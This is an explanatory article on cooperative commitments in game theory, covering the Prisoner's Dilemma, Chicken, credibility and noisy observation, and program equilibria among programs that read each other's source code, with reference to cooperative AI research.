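# Cooperative commitments between agents and the forecast of the other party's response

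## Background: games, commitments and conditional responses

A cooperative commitment is a binding restriction that an agent places on its own later behaviour so that another agent finds cooperation worthwhile. For example, a supplier makes a cooperative commitment by signing a contract with a penalty for late delivery. The agent may be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. An agent that commits gives up options, and it makes up for that loss only if the other party responds as hoped. The agent therefore has to forecast the response before it commits. The other party is called the *counterpart*, and its *response policy* is the rule by which its behaviour depends on what the agent commits to.

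### Three base games

Game theorists describe an interaction by listing the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. The *base game* is this bare description, before anyone adds commitments to it. The best-known base game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (the agent's first, then the counterpart's):

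| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A *best response* is the action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. Against a cooperator, the agent earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a defector, it earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is the best response in both cases, so cooperation is a *dominated* action, meaning that another action does better whatever the counterpart does. The counterpart faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 0. That outcome is the table's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

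Joint defection is also a poor outcome, because moving to joint cooperation would raise each side's payoff by 2. A change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off is called a *Pareto improvement*. Political scientists have used the game to model arms races, in which two states both build weapons although both would prefer that neither did. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that the players already have complete information, so better understanding or communication does not change their incentive to defect.

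If a lone defector earns 1 instead of 3, the game becomes an *assurance game*, often called the stag hunt after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. Cooperation is now the best response to cooperation (2 against 1), and defection is still the best response to defection (0 against −1), so joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria. Neither agent is tempted to defect against a cooperator, but each may doubt that the other will cooperate. With these payoffs, an agent does better by cooperating if it thinks the other's chance of cooperating is above one half, and better by defecting if it thinks the chance is below that.

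Lowering the payoff of joint defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 0 to −5 gives *Chicken*. Two drivers speed towards each other; cooperating means swerving and defecting means driving on. A driver's best response is to drive on if the other will swerve (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and to swerve if the other will drive on (−1 rather than −5). In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. In a third, each driver independently drives on with probability 1/5, so they crash in one encounter out of 25. A crash is a case of *miscoordination*, in which the players' choices do not fit together and so produce an outcome worse for everyone than some available alternative.

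### Committing to an action or to a policy

From here on, a *commitment* is a binding restriction that an agent places on its own later behaviour and that others can observe or verify. An *unconditional commitment*, such as "I will cooperate", fixes an action or set of actions whatever the counterpart does. A *conditional commitment*, such as "I will cooperate if you do", fixes a policy, which is a rule whose prescribed action depends on the counterpart's action, commitment or program. Nobody can tell which action a conditional commitment will lead to without knowing something about the counterpart.

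Which sort an agent needs depends on the base game. Suppose that the agent commits first, in full view, and that the counterpart then plays its best response. In the assurance game an unconditional commitment to cooperate is enough, because it removes the counterpart's doubt. In Chicken the profitable commitment is to drive on, which a driver can make by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The counterpart swerves and the committed driver earns 3. (If both drivers have the same idea, both wheels are on the road and each gets −5.)

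Unconditional commitments don't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If an agent binds itself to cooperate, its counterpart gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so the counterpart defects and the agent gets −1. If the agent binds itself to defect, the outcome is still mutual defection. But if the agent commits to cooperate if and only if the counterpart cooperates, the counterpart gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so cooperation becomes its best response. Dafoe and colleagues use this case to show why conditional commitments can be much more powerful than unconditional ones.

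To match its counterpart's action, an agent has to act second or use a mechanism that acts for it once the counterpart has moved. When both sides move at once, neither has an action to react to, so the condition has to refer to something that already exists, such as the counterpart's own commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of an AI system that will cooperate if and only if its counterpart has committed to the same strategy. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that when human players face a game with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, simultaneous choice requires a promise from each side. If the players move in turn, one promise is enough, but the second player has to make it, and it has to depend on what the first player does.

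Conditional commitments are harder to build than unconditional ones, probably because they bind an agent to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most conditional commitments in use are *multilateral*, taking effect only once several parties consent, as a contract does. A set of *unilateral* commitments, which each party makes alone, can sometimes achieve the same result. Their example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in the United States, in which each member state commits to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, provided that enough other states have made the same commitment.

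### Threats and promises

In Schelling's narrower use of the word, a commitment fixes a course of action, whereas a threat fixes a course of reaction that the agent would rather not carry out if the occasion arose. His everyday example is a driver who threatens to bump any car that refuses to give way. The driver does not want a collision, even after the other car pulls out, and benefits only if the other driver believes the threat and brakes. Schelling calls an announcement of something the agent would want to do anyway a *warning*. A householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, but he would be making a threat if he said he would shoot.

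Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. For example, the owner of a new car can threaten to smash an old one with it. The owner of the old car has less to lose but still prefers braking to a collision, so he will brake if he is convinced that the other driver will otherwise hit him.

A promise binds an agent to do something that the counterpart wants but that the agent will later be tempted not to do. Schelling's example is a legal privilege of corporations, the "right" to be sued. A firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, since the lender hands over the money now and has no control over repayment. Being open to a lawsuit lets the firm make a promise the lender can rely on. A kidnapper and his prisoner have no such device. The kidnapper would like to release the prisoner, who would gladly swear never to identify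 him. Both would be better off if the oath were binding, but neither can find a way to make it so.

Schelling ended up treating "threat" and "promise" as names for two aspects of one tactic, binding oneself selectively and conditionally. Suppose an agent with the payoffs above commits to cooperate if and only if its counterpart cooperates. Its commitment to defect against a defector is only a warning, because by then it would prefer to defect anyway (0 against −1). Its commitment to cooperate with a cooperator is a promise, because keeping it lowers the agent's payoff by 1, from 3 to 2. So this standard solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma contains no threat in Schelling's strict sense. Other bargains combine a threat with a promise. Schelling notes that the authorities cannot get spies to reveal themselves by threatening relentless pursuit alone; they also have to offer immunity to those who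 come forward.

### Credibility and verification

The effect of a commitment depends on whether the counterpart believes it. The Effective Altruism Foundation's 2019 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, defines *credibility* as the question of whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says it will do. By default, agents often lack such a reason. For example, once a target has refused to give in, the threatener gains nothing by carrying out the threat, and a target who sees this will refuse. Game theorists have a stricter equilibrium concept for such cases, *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which requires the players' strategies to still be in equilibrium from every later stage of the game onwards. This requirement rules out both empty threats and unsupported promises.

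People do not always behave as the stricter concept requires. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but in experiments people regularly reject unfair ones. A disposition to anger can make a threat credible even when carrying it out would be against the person's material interest.

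An agent without such a disposition has to make its commitments credible in some other way. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, groups the methods into reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Dafoe and colleagues similarly distinguish "hard" devices, which remove options altogether (an invading army burns its boats), from "soft" devices, which attach a penalty to breaking one's word. The penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent that has promised to match cooperation gains 1 by cheating, so a fine of 2 is enough to secure the promise, but a fine of one half is not.

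A commitment also has to stay in place. Schelling imagined a buyer who is willing to pay $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A seller who sees the bet has good reason to accept $16,000. But the seller could also offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet, and then the buyer and seller would be bargaining over the original price range again.

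*Verification* is the counterpart's check that the restriction exists and covers the case at hand. It is one of several sources of credibility. A trader with a long record of honest dealing may be believed without it, but strangers who meet only once may have little else to rely on. If the seller in Schelling's story never learns of the bet, or cannot tell whether it is real, the buyer has restricted himself without gaining any bargaining advantage.

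### Why software may differ, and who studies it

Nobody can read another person's intentions, and the usual substitutes, such as contracts and reputation, depend on courts or repeated dealings. A program's behaviour, however, follows from its source code, which another program can in principle read before acting. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI systems might commit by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Dafoe and colleagues point to trusted hardware and "smart contracts", programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically, as ways to make conditional commitments without a central authority. Sun, Crapis and colleagues write in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that cryptographic devices already coordinate trading algorithms and other automated agents with real money at stake, though commitment mechanisms in general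 still have weaknesses in privacy and integrity.

AI systems may well be hard to read. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, notes that the idea of agents checking each other's source code comes from a time when researchers expected AI to rest on compact, elegant designs. Systems that learn their behaviour in large and complex environments may be about as opaque to one another as human brains are, and they lack the shared evolutionary history that helps people judge each other's honesty. Even a system that rebuilt itself to be readable could have changed something in its surroundings beforehand, which an inspection of its code would miss. A readable program also may not control what the agent does. The Effective Altruism Foundation imagines two robots that show each other their programs and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Unless something ties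 the program's output to the robot's finger, a robot can show a program that makes one choice and then press the button for the other. Leskelä still thinks later systems might redesign themselves to be transparent if this brought them enough gains from trade, so the ability to commit could start out poor and improve.

Two research areas deal with these questions. One is *cooperative AI*, which Dafoe and colleagues set out as a field in 2020. It is AI research that aims to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They organise it around four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. Under commitment, they include the task of predicting how agents will respond when others commit. They also warn that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones, as one would expect, since threats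 and promises have much in common.

*Open-source game theory* is narrower and more mathematical, and studies games between agents that can read each other's source code. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda took the name from a 2019 article by Critch, and Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) also use it in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They have human institutions in mind as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. Work in the area usually looks for equilibria between the designers who choose which programs to submit. Critch and colleagues think the analysis should start a step earlier, with how a single game between two fully visible programs will end. Their theorems include programs that seem bound to defect against each other but cooperate, and others that do the reverse. They argue that a designer who cannot foresee such outcomes can hardly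 be playing a best response.

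## How the expected response enters the decision to commit

An agent that commits to cooperate accepts a certain cost in return for an uncertain change in the counterpart's behaviour, and two probabilities are enough to compare them. Let q be the chance that the counterpart cooperates if the agent commits to cooperate. Let r be the chance that the counterpart cooperates if the agent makes no commitment and defects. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier, an agent that commits expects 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1, and an agent that defects expects 3r. Committing pays when 3q − 1 is greater than 3r, which is the same as

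q − r > 1/3.

The counterpart's cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 3 whether the agent cooperates (2 instead of −1) or defects (3 instead of 0). The agent's own cooperation lowers its payoff by 1 whether the counterpart cooperates (2 instead of 3) or defects (−1 instead of 0). By committing, the agent gives up 1 to raise the probability that the counterpart cooperates from r to q. In other games, the loss from cooperating may depend on the counterpart's move. The agent then needs more than the difference between q and r to decide, but it still compares its expected payoff with and without the commitment.

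A friendly counterpart is therefore not in itself a reason to commit. If the counterpart cooperates nine times in ten whatever the agent does, the agent expects 1.7 from committing and 2.7 from defecting. If a warier counterpart cooperates half the time with a committed agent and one time in ten otherwise, the agent expects 0.5 from committing and 0.3 from defecting. It should then commit, even though it would expect a higher payoff with the friendly counterpart.

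Past records can mislead an agent about the effect of committing. A firm might find that when suppliers committed to cooperate, their customers cooperated in 80% of cases. This estimates q, the probability of cooperation with a commitment, but the firm also needs r, the probability that the same customers would have cooperated without one. If suppliers mostly commit to customers they already trust, r may be nearly as high.

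The agent doesn't have to know either probability exactly. The gain from committing, 3q − 1 − 3r, is linear in q and r, so an uncertain agent can use its average estimate of each. If it thinks that q − r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, it should use the average, 0.4, and commit, for an expected gain of 0.2, even though half the time it will turn out to have lost by committing.

### Counterparts that maximise their payoffs

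In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a counterpart that cares only about the payoffs in the table defects against a committed cooperator, so q is 0 and the committed agent gets −1. Without the commitment, the agent expects 3r, which is at least 0, so committing leaves it worse off whatever r is. In a single game, q can exceed r by 1/3 only if the counterpart also cares about something not in the table, such as fairness or its reputation with third parties.

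In the assurance game, a lone defector gets 1 instead of 3, so the same kind of counterpart cooperates with a committed cooperator. That means q is 1 and the agent gets 2, the highest payoff in the game. If the agent had stayed uncommitted and put the chance of cooperation at 40%, its best choice would have been to defect, for an expected payoff of 0.4.

### Ruling out some of one's own actions

An unconditional commitment can leave a player more than one action. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, studied a two-stage game in which players first commit to a subset of their strategies and then play the game that remains. Both players restrict themselves simultaneously, and each may keep every action, drop one, or drop all but one. A general who burns a bridge behind his troops makes this kind of commitment, as does a candidate who promises not to raise taxes by more than a stated percentage.

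Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, illustrates Renou's model with these payoffs (the agent's first; Ishii gives the actions letters, and the names here are added):

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent always does better by defecting, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the counterpart does best by matching whatever the agent does. Without commitments, both defect and each gets 1. If the agent rules out defection and the counterpart rules out nothing, the counterpart gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Its chance of cooperating therefore rises from 0 to 1, and each side gets 2. The agent has no reason to undo its commitment, because if it had kept the option of defecting, the counterpart would have expected it to defect and would have defected too.

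In a single Prisoner's Dilemma the same procedure achieves nothing, because the counterpart does best by defecting whatever the agent has ruled out. The counterpart could rule out defection for itself, but it would be worse off. In any one-shot game where the counterpart has a dominant action, no unconditional commitment by the agent will change the counterpart's choice. Such commitments can help only where the counterpart's best response depends on what it expects the agent to do.

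Even where commitments help, committing to a single action may not be best. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) studied a leader who commits to choosing at random with stated odds, after which a second player chooses a best reply. The leader does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In Ishii's example, an agent that commits to cooperate half the time earns more than one that commits to always cooperate. The counterpart expects 1 from cooperating and 0.5 from defecting, so it still cooperates, and the agent averages 2.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader's best commitment is to defect, which earns the same 0 as before.

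When both sides can restrict themselves, the order in which they do so may matter as well. Ishii built a game in which each player has five actions and gets 1 without commitments. With one round of commitments, they can get at most 2 each if they don't randomise over them. With four rounds, one can get 9 and the other 10. The players take turns giving up tempting actions, and each concession makes it safe for the other player to give up more.

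*Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) studies games in which two players each choose a number from a range, such as a tax rate, and each player's payoff has a single peak for any given choice by the other. In these games, extra rounds of commitment reach no outcome that one round could not. The paper also proves that, in all but exceptional cases, commitments cannot bring the players to an efficient outcome, meaning one where neither could gain without the other losing. They can sometimes still improve on the original equilibrium. In one example, two countries use such commitments to moderate a race to the bottom in taxes.

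Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma changes the conclusion. Renou showed that the power to commit can lead to efficiency when the players meet a fixed number of times. A strategy for a repeated game can depend on earlier moves, so an agent that rules out all strategies but one can in effect make a conditional commitment. Suppose the game above lasts ten rounds, and the agent commits to cooperate until the counterpart defects and to defect from then on. The counterpart does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, which earns it 21 and the agent 17. Without any commitment, payoff-maximising players who reason backwards from the last round would defect throughout and earn nothing.

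The option to commit can sometimes lead players to cooperate even if neither uses it. In *Coordinating by Not Committing*, Dutta and Ishii (2013) let two players restrict their actions over several rounds, at a small cost each time, and also let them give up the right to make further commitments. In the stag hunt, the only equilibrium outcome is then the efficient one, provided that the players don't randomise over their commitments, and they can reach it without committing to anything. A player who doubted that the other would cooperate could have committed to cooperate, which would have led the other to do the same. Since it didn't, the other can infer that it expects cooperation. This reasoning requires both players to know the payoffs and trust each other's logic, and Dutta and Ishii warn that in other games the ability to commit does not necessarily lead to more efficient outcomes.

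### A conditional commitment among mixed counterparts

A conditional commitment calls for a different forecast. Suppose the agent can bind itself to cooperate if and only if its counterpart cooperates with it, and that the counterpart is one of three types. With probability s it is an unconditional cooperator, with probability c it is a conditional cooperator like the agent, and otherwise it is a defector. Assume also that two conditional cooperators who meet will recognise each other and cooperate, which takes some care to arrange when each one's commitment refers to the other's. The agent's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are then:

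| Agent's policy | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a defector | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3s |
| Commit to cooperate | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3(s + c) − 1 |
| Commit to cooperate conditionally | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2(s + c) |

Conditional cooperation beats defection when 2(s + c) > 3s, which simplifies to 2c > s. Compared with defecting, the agent loses 1 when it meets an unconditional cooperator it could have exploited, and gains 2 when it meets a conditional one. Conditional cooperation is therefore better when there is more than one conditional cooperator for every two unconditional ones. Defectors don't affect the comparison, since the agent gets 0 from them either way.

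The unconditional commitment follows the earlier rule with q = s + c and r = s, so it beats defection only when c exceeds 1/3. If s and c are both 0.2, the agent expects −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 from unconditional cooperation, 0.6 from defection and 0.8 from conditional cooperation. Only the conditional commitment is worth making, because it avoids the loss of 1 against the other 60%, who defect.

Defectors matter again if building or proving the commitment lowers the agent's payoff. If it lowers the payoff by 0.1, the agent needs 2c − s to exceed 0.1. In a population with no unconditional cooperators and 95% defectors, the gain from the remaining 5% would only just offset that loss.

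Commitments with finer conditions can remove the need to forecast the other party's response. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes a divorcing couple whose payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse may hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one, or choose an action without a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse who cooperates without a lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer therefore earns 3 against a spouse who cooperates without a lawyer and 2 against another flexible lawyer. This choice is *weakly dominant* because it never does worse than any alternative, so a spouse can make it without estimating s or c.

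That conclusion depends on the short list of lawyers. If the list also included a lawyer who cooperates only with clients of tough lawyers, a spouse who expected to face that lawyer would do better to hire a tough one. An agent again needs to forecast the other party's response once some counterparts might penalise the policy it is considering.

Conditional commitments are also common in trade. Kalai and colleagues mention retailers who promise to match any competitor's price, and cite earlier work showing that such promises can make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller. A price cut wins few customers if rivals match it at once, so the sellers cooperate in keeping prices high and their customers pay more.

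### Whether the counterpart sees the commitment in time

Suppose the counterpart sees the commitment with probability p and otherwise behaves as though the agent had made none. The difference between q and r is then p times what it would be if the counterpart always saw the commitment. If the counterpart cooperates exactly when it sees that the agent is committed, an unconditional commitment in the standard game benefits the agent only when p exceeds 1/3.

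Timing matters for the same reason. A counterpart that has already moved, or that moves at the same moment, can't respond to a commitment it hasn't seen. Unless it predicted the commitment, q equals r and the agent loses 1. The counterpart also has to see a conditional commitment before moving, even if the agent acts on that commitment only afterwards.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that imperfect observation does far more damage than a factor of p. His finding was that even a slight amount of noise in observing the first player's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the claim with a simplified market game. The leader picks S or C, the follower receives a signal of the leader's choice, and the follower then picks S or C as well. The payoffs in German marks were:

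| | Follower picks S | Follower picks C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader picks S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader picks C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Choosing S lowers the leader's payoff by 1.60 whatever the follower does, and the follower's choice of S raises it by 3.20. The leader therefore benefits from committing to S when doing so raises the probability that the follower picks S by more than 0.5. The follower does best by matching the leader's choice, so with a perfect signal the leader can pick S and earn 4.80, instead of the 3.20 it would earn if both moved at once.

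Now suppose the signal is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower trusted it, q would be 0.99 and r would be 0.01, and the leader would still gain by choosing S. But in an equilibrium where neither player randomises, the follower is certain of the leader's choice before the signal arrives. If it expects S and the signal shows C, it attributes this to error and picks S anyway. The leader could then switch to C and get 6.40, so choosing S cannot be part of such an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, the leader chooses C and the follower picks C whatever the signal shows. Because the follower disregards the signal, q equals r and the commitment is worthless.

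*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Van Damme and Hurkens's reply, argues that the result depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome without noise, provided the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's version with 1% noise, the leader picks S 99% of the time. The follower picks S always after an S signal and about 49% of the time after a C signal. These probabilities make q − r exactly one half, so the leader is willing to randomise, and because the leader sometimes picks C, the follower has a reason to look at the signal. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the analysis to more players. For typical payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when the noise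 is small.

Huck and Müller's subjects, most of them economics undergraduates in Berlin, behaved much as van Damme and Hurkens would expect. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, 7 of 20 chose S in the first round and 14 of 20 in the fifth. In an extra session with 10% noise and ten rounds, the number rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Followers mostly treated the signal as fact, and across the noisy sessions those who received an S signal picked C in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned that q was well above r and committed accordingly. The groups were small and the game very simple, but the inexperienced leaders who did not choose S in the first round seem to have wrongly forecast how followers would respond.

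A small cost of observing the leader's action can remove the value of commitment, just as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that, in many standard games, such a cost to the follower brings equilibrium payoffs back to what they would be if nobody could observe the action. A follower who is sure of what it would see has no reason to pay to look. The value of commitment returns if the players are boundedly rational.

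Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, object that all these negative results hold only if the follower has no doubt about the leader's behaviour. In practice a follower will usually have some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, and then the information is worth having. This seems right for most commitments between strangers, and it applies even more strongly to agents whose workings are hard to understand.

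Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's own example also shows why the agent has to forecast what its counterpart expects. A leader gets 6 if neither side gives way. If it commits, it gets 7 from a follower who gives way and 4 from one who stands firm. The follower sees the commitment with probability p, and gives way if it does. Otherwise, it has to guess whether the leader has committed. If it guesses that the leader has not, it stands firm, so committing earns the leader 4 + 3p on average, which beats 6 only when p exceeds 2/3. If it guesses that the leader has committed, it gives way, so committing always earns the leader 7. A leader who held back would then get 10 from a follower who saw nothing and 6 from one who saw that it had not committed, an average of 10 − 4p. The leader therefore keeps to the commitment only when p is at least 3/4. Between 2/3 and 3/4, the game has no equilibrium unless the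 players randomise.

### When the forecast is wrong

The agent makes these calculations with its own estimates, which may be mistaken. Nash equilibrium does not allow for such mistakes, because it requires each player's choice to be the best one against what the others actually do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses a weaker concept, *subjective equilibrium*, from Kalai and Lehrer (1995). In the paper's model, each player submits a program that chooses an action after reading the other players' programs, so each program is a conditional commitment. Each player's beliefs are a probability distribution over the programs the others might submit. The programs and beliefs together form a subjective equilibrium if every player's program gives it the highest expected payoff under its own beliefs, whether or not those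 beliefs are accurate.

Two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma can both end up with nothing because each thinks the other will probably cooperate unconditionally. Suppose each believes that the other is an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.6 and a conditional cooperator with probability 0.2. Each expects 1.8 from defecting and 1.6 from committing to cooperate conditionally, so both defect and get 0. If the two probabilities were swapped, each would expect 0.6 from defecting and 1.6 from committing, so both would commit and get 2. Each agent puts the chance of a cooperative counterpart at 80% in both cases, so the outcome depends on how much of that cooperation they believe is conditional.

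Under this concept, suitable beliefs can justify many different programs, including incompatible demands that end in deadlock because each side was confident that the other would yield. DiGiovanni and colleagues accept this because they want results that do not require the players to have guessed correctly. They look for programs that a player would prefer under any beliefs that meet stated conditions.

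Experience would correct only part of the two defectors' mistake. An agent that keeps defecting soon learns how many of its counterparts cooperate unconditionally, because only they still cooperate with it. Conditional cooperators defect against it, just as defectors do. To tell the two groups apart, the agent has to see their policies or try the commitment.

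## Programs that read each other's code

When both sides move at once, a conditional commitment has to refer to something that exists before anyone acts, such as a computer program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's 1945 idea that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In the paper's example, two programmers share a computer, and each has to decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would most like the other to do so alone, which makes the choice a Prisoner's Dilemma. Instead of deciding directly, each programmer submits a program that can read the other's program before it decides.

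### The program game

In a *program game*, each player submits a program, and the programs choose the actions in the base game. All players submit at the same time, each picking from a set of allowed programs. Every program takes the other players' programs as its input and returns an action. With two players, the programs p₁ and p₂ produce the actions

a₁ = p₁(p₂) and a₂ = p₂(p₁),

and each player gets whatever the base game pays for that pair of actions. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one alone. It is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. In the base game, a player's choice cannot affect what the counterpart does at the same moment. In the program game it can, because the counterpart's program reads the player's program before returning an action.

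These definitions work only if every program finishes running. Consider a program that runs its counterpart's program and copies the result. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates. But if it is paired with a copy of itself, each program keeps running the other and neither returns an action, so the players have no payoffs. Whether a program halts can therefore depend on its counterpart, so the requirement has to apply to the set of allowed programs as a whole. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call a set *mutually halting* if every program in it stops and returns an action when given any program from the set as input. Tennenholtz meets the requirement with a simple language without loops, in which every branch ends in an action. A player who submits a faulty program gets a very low payoff and the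 others get very high ones, so nobody gains by submitting one.

Circular conditions cause the same trouble outside computing. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who promise to match each other's action could end up both cooperating or both defecting. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome fits both promises. The earlier theory of metagames, from 1971, avoided such circles by arranging commitments in an infinite hierarchy, with each level responding to the level below. Kalai and colleagues think the theory's complexity may be why it found few applications.

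Their solution is to let a commitment respond to the other commitment rather than to the resulting action. Each advertisement must yield one selling price for every advertisement the competitor might post. If both retailers post $500 and promise to undercut the competitor's *posted* price by $50, both sell at $450, without circularity. A program that reads its counterpart's code and always halts also meets this requirement.

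### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the counterpart's program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. DiGiovanni and colleagues quote a version by McAfee from 1984, and list Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz among later work on programs that condition on each other's code. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. The program only compares two texts, so it always halts. With the standard payoffs, it does as follows against itself and against the two programs that ignore their input:

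| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Identical-code program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| **Always defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Identical-code program** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose both players submit the identical-code program, so that each gets 2. If one player submits any other text instead, the counterpart's program defects. The deviator then gets 0 by defecting, −1 by cooperating, or an average between the two by randomising. Every deviation therefore lowers the player's payoff by at least 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium. No program can get the 3 that a defector earns against a cooperator in the base game, because the counterpart's program cooperates only with a copy of itself, and a copy would also cooperate.

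Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If the counterpart submits "always defect", the agent gets 0 from any program that defects against it and less from any other, so it can't improve on submitting "always defect" itself. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which the players don't randomise is also a program equilibrium, with each player submitting a program that always plays that player's equilibrium action.

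The identical-code program, like the flexible lawyer in the divorce example, never earns less than the alternatives in the table. This is no longer guaranteed if players may also submit a program that cooperates only with "always defect".

### Which payoffs commitments can sustain

The identical-code program punishes deviation by defecting. Tennenholtz extended the idea to other games by substituting the harshest punishment available in each. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 0, because the counterpart can defect and the player's best response is then to defect too. A combination of payoffs is *individually rational* if every player gets at least its minimax payoff. Tennenholtz proved that, among the payoff combinations players can produce by choosing their actions independently,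 possibly at random, program equilibria can sustain exactly those that are individually rational.

The proof uses a longer version of the identical-code program. Its text contains an agreed plan, which gives each player an action or a set of odds, and a punishment for each player. All players submit the same text, and each copy knows which player it represents. It compares the other programs with its own, one after another. If player 3's program differs, the copy plays its part in holding player 3 to the minimax payoff and stops. If all the programs match, it plays its part of the plan. A lone deviator gets at most its minimax payoff, so deviating doesn't pay. (If several players deviate together, the program punishes only the first it finds. The theorem does not cover that case.)

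Even the Prisoner's Dilemma allows a wide range of deals. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability x and the counterpart with probability y. The agent's expected payoff is 3y − x and the counterpart's is 3x − y. Any x and y that give both at least 0 can be part of a program equilibrium. For example, both can always cooperate and get 2 each. The agent can also always cooperate while the counterpart does so half the time, which gives the agent 0.5 and the counterpart 2.5. The agent accepts this because a different program would get it at most 0.

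Punishing a deviator doesn't lower the punisher's own payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it may in other games. In Chicken, a player can hold its counterpart to the minimax payoff of −1 by driving on. If the deviator also drives on, they crash and the punisher gets −5 instead of the −1 it would have got by swerving. This punishment is a threat in Schelling's sense, and it is credible only because the program carries it out automatically. In equilibrium nobody deviates, so the threat is never carried out, but a player who submitted the wrong file by accident could cause a crash.

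Kalai and colleagues extended the range of payoffs further with their *commitment folk theorem*. The name comes from a well-known result about repeated games, in which players sustain the same range of payoffs by punishing deviations in later rounds. They illustrate the difficulty with this game:

| | Counterpart fights | Counterpart relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
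| **Agent relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can guarantee itself at least 2 by fighting. If a fair coin decides which player fights and which relinquishes, they average 5 each. If they randomise independently, they will sometimes both fight or both relinquish, and the most they can average on equal terms is 3.125 each, by each fighting with probability 5/8.

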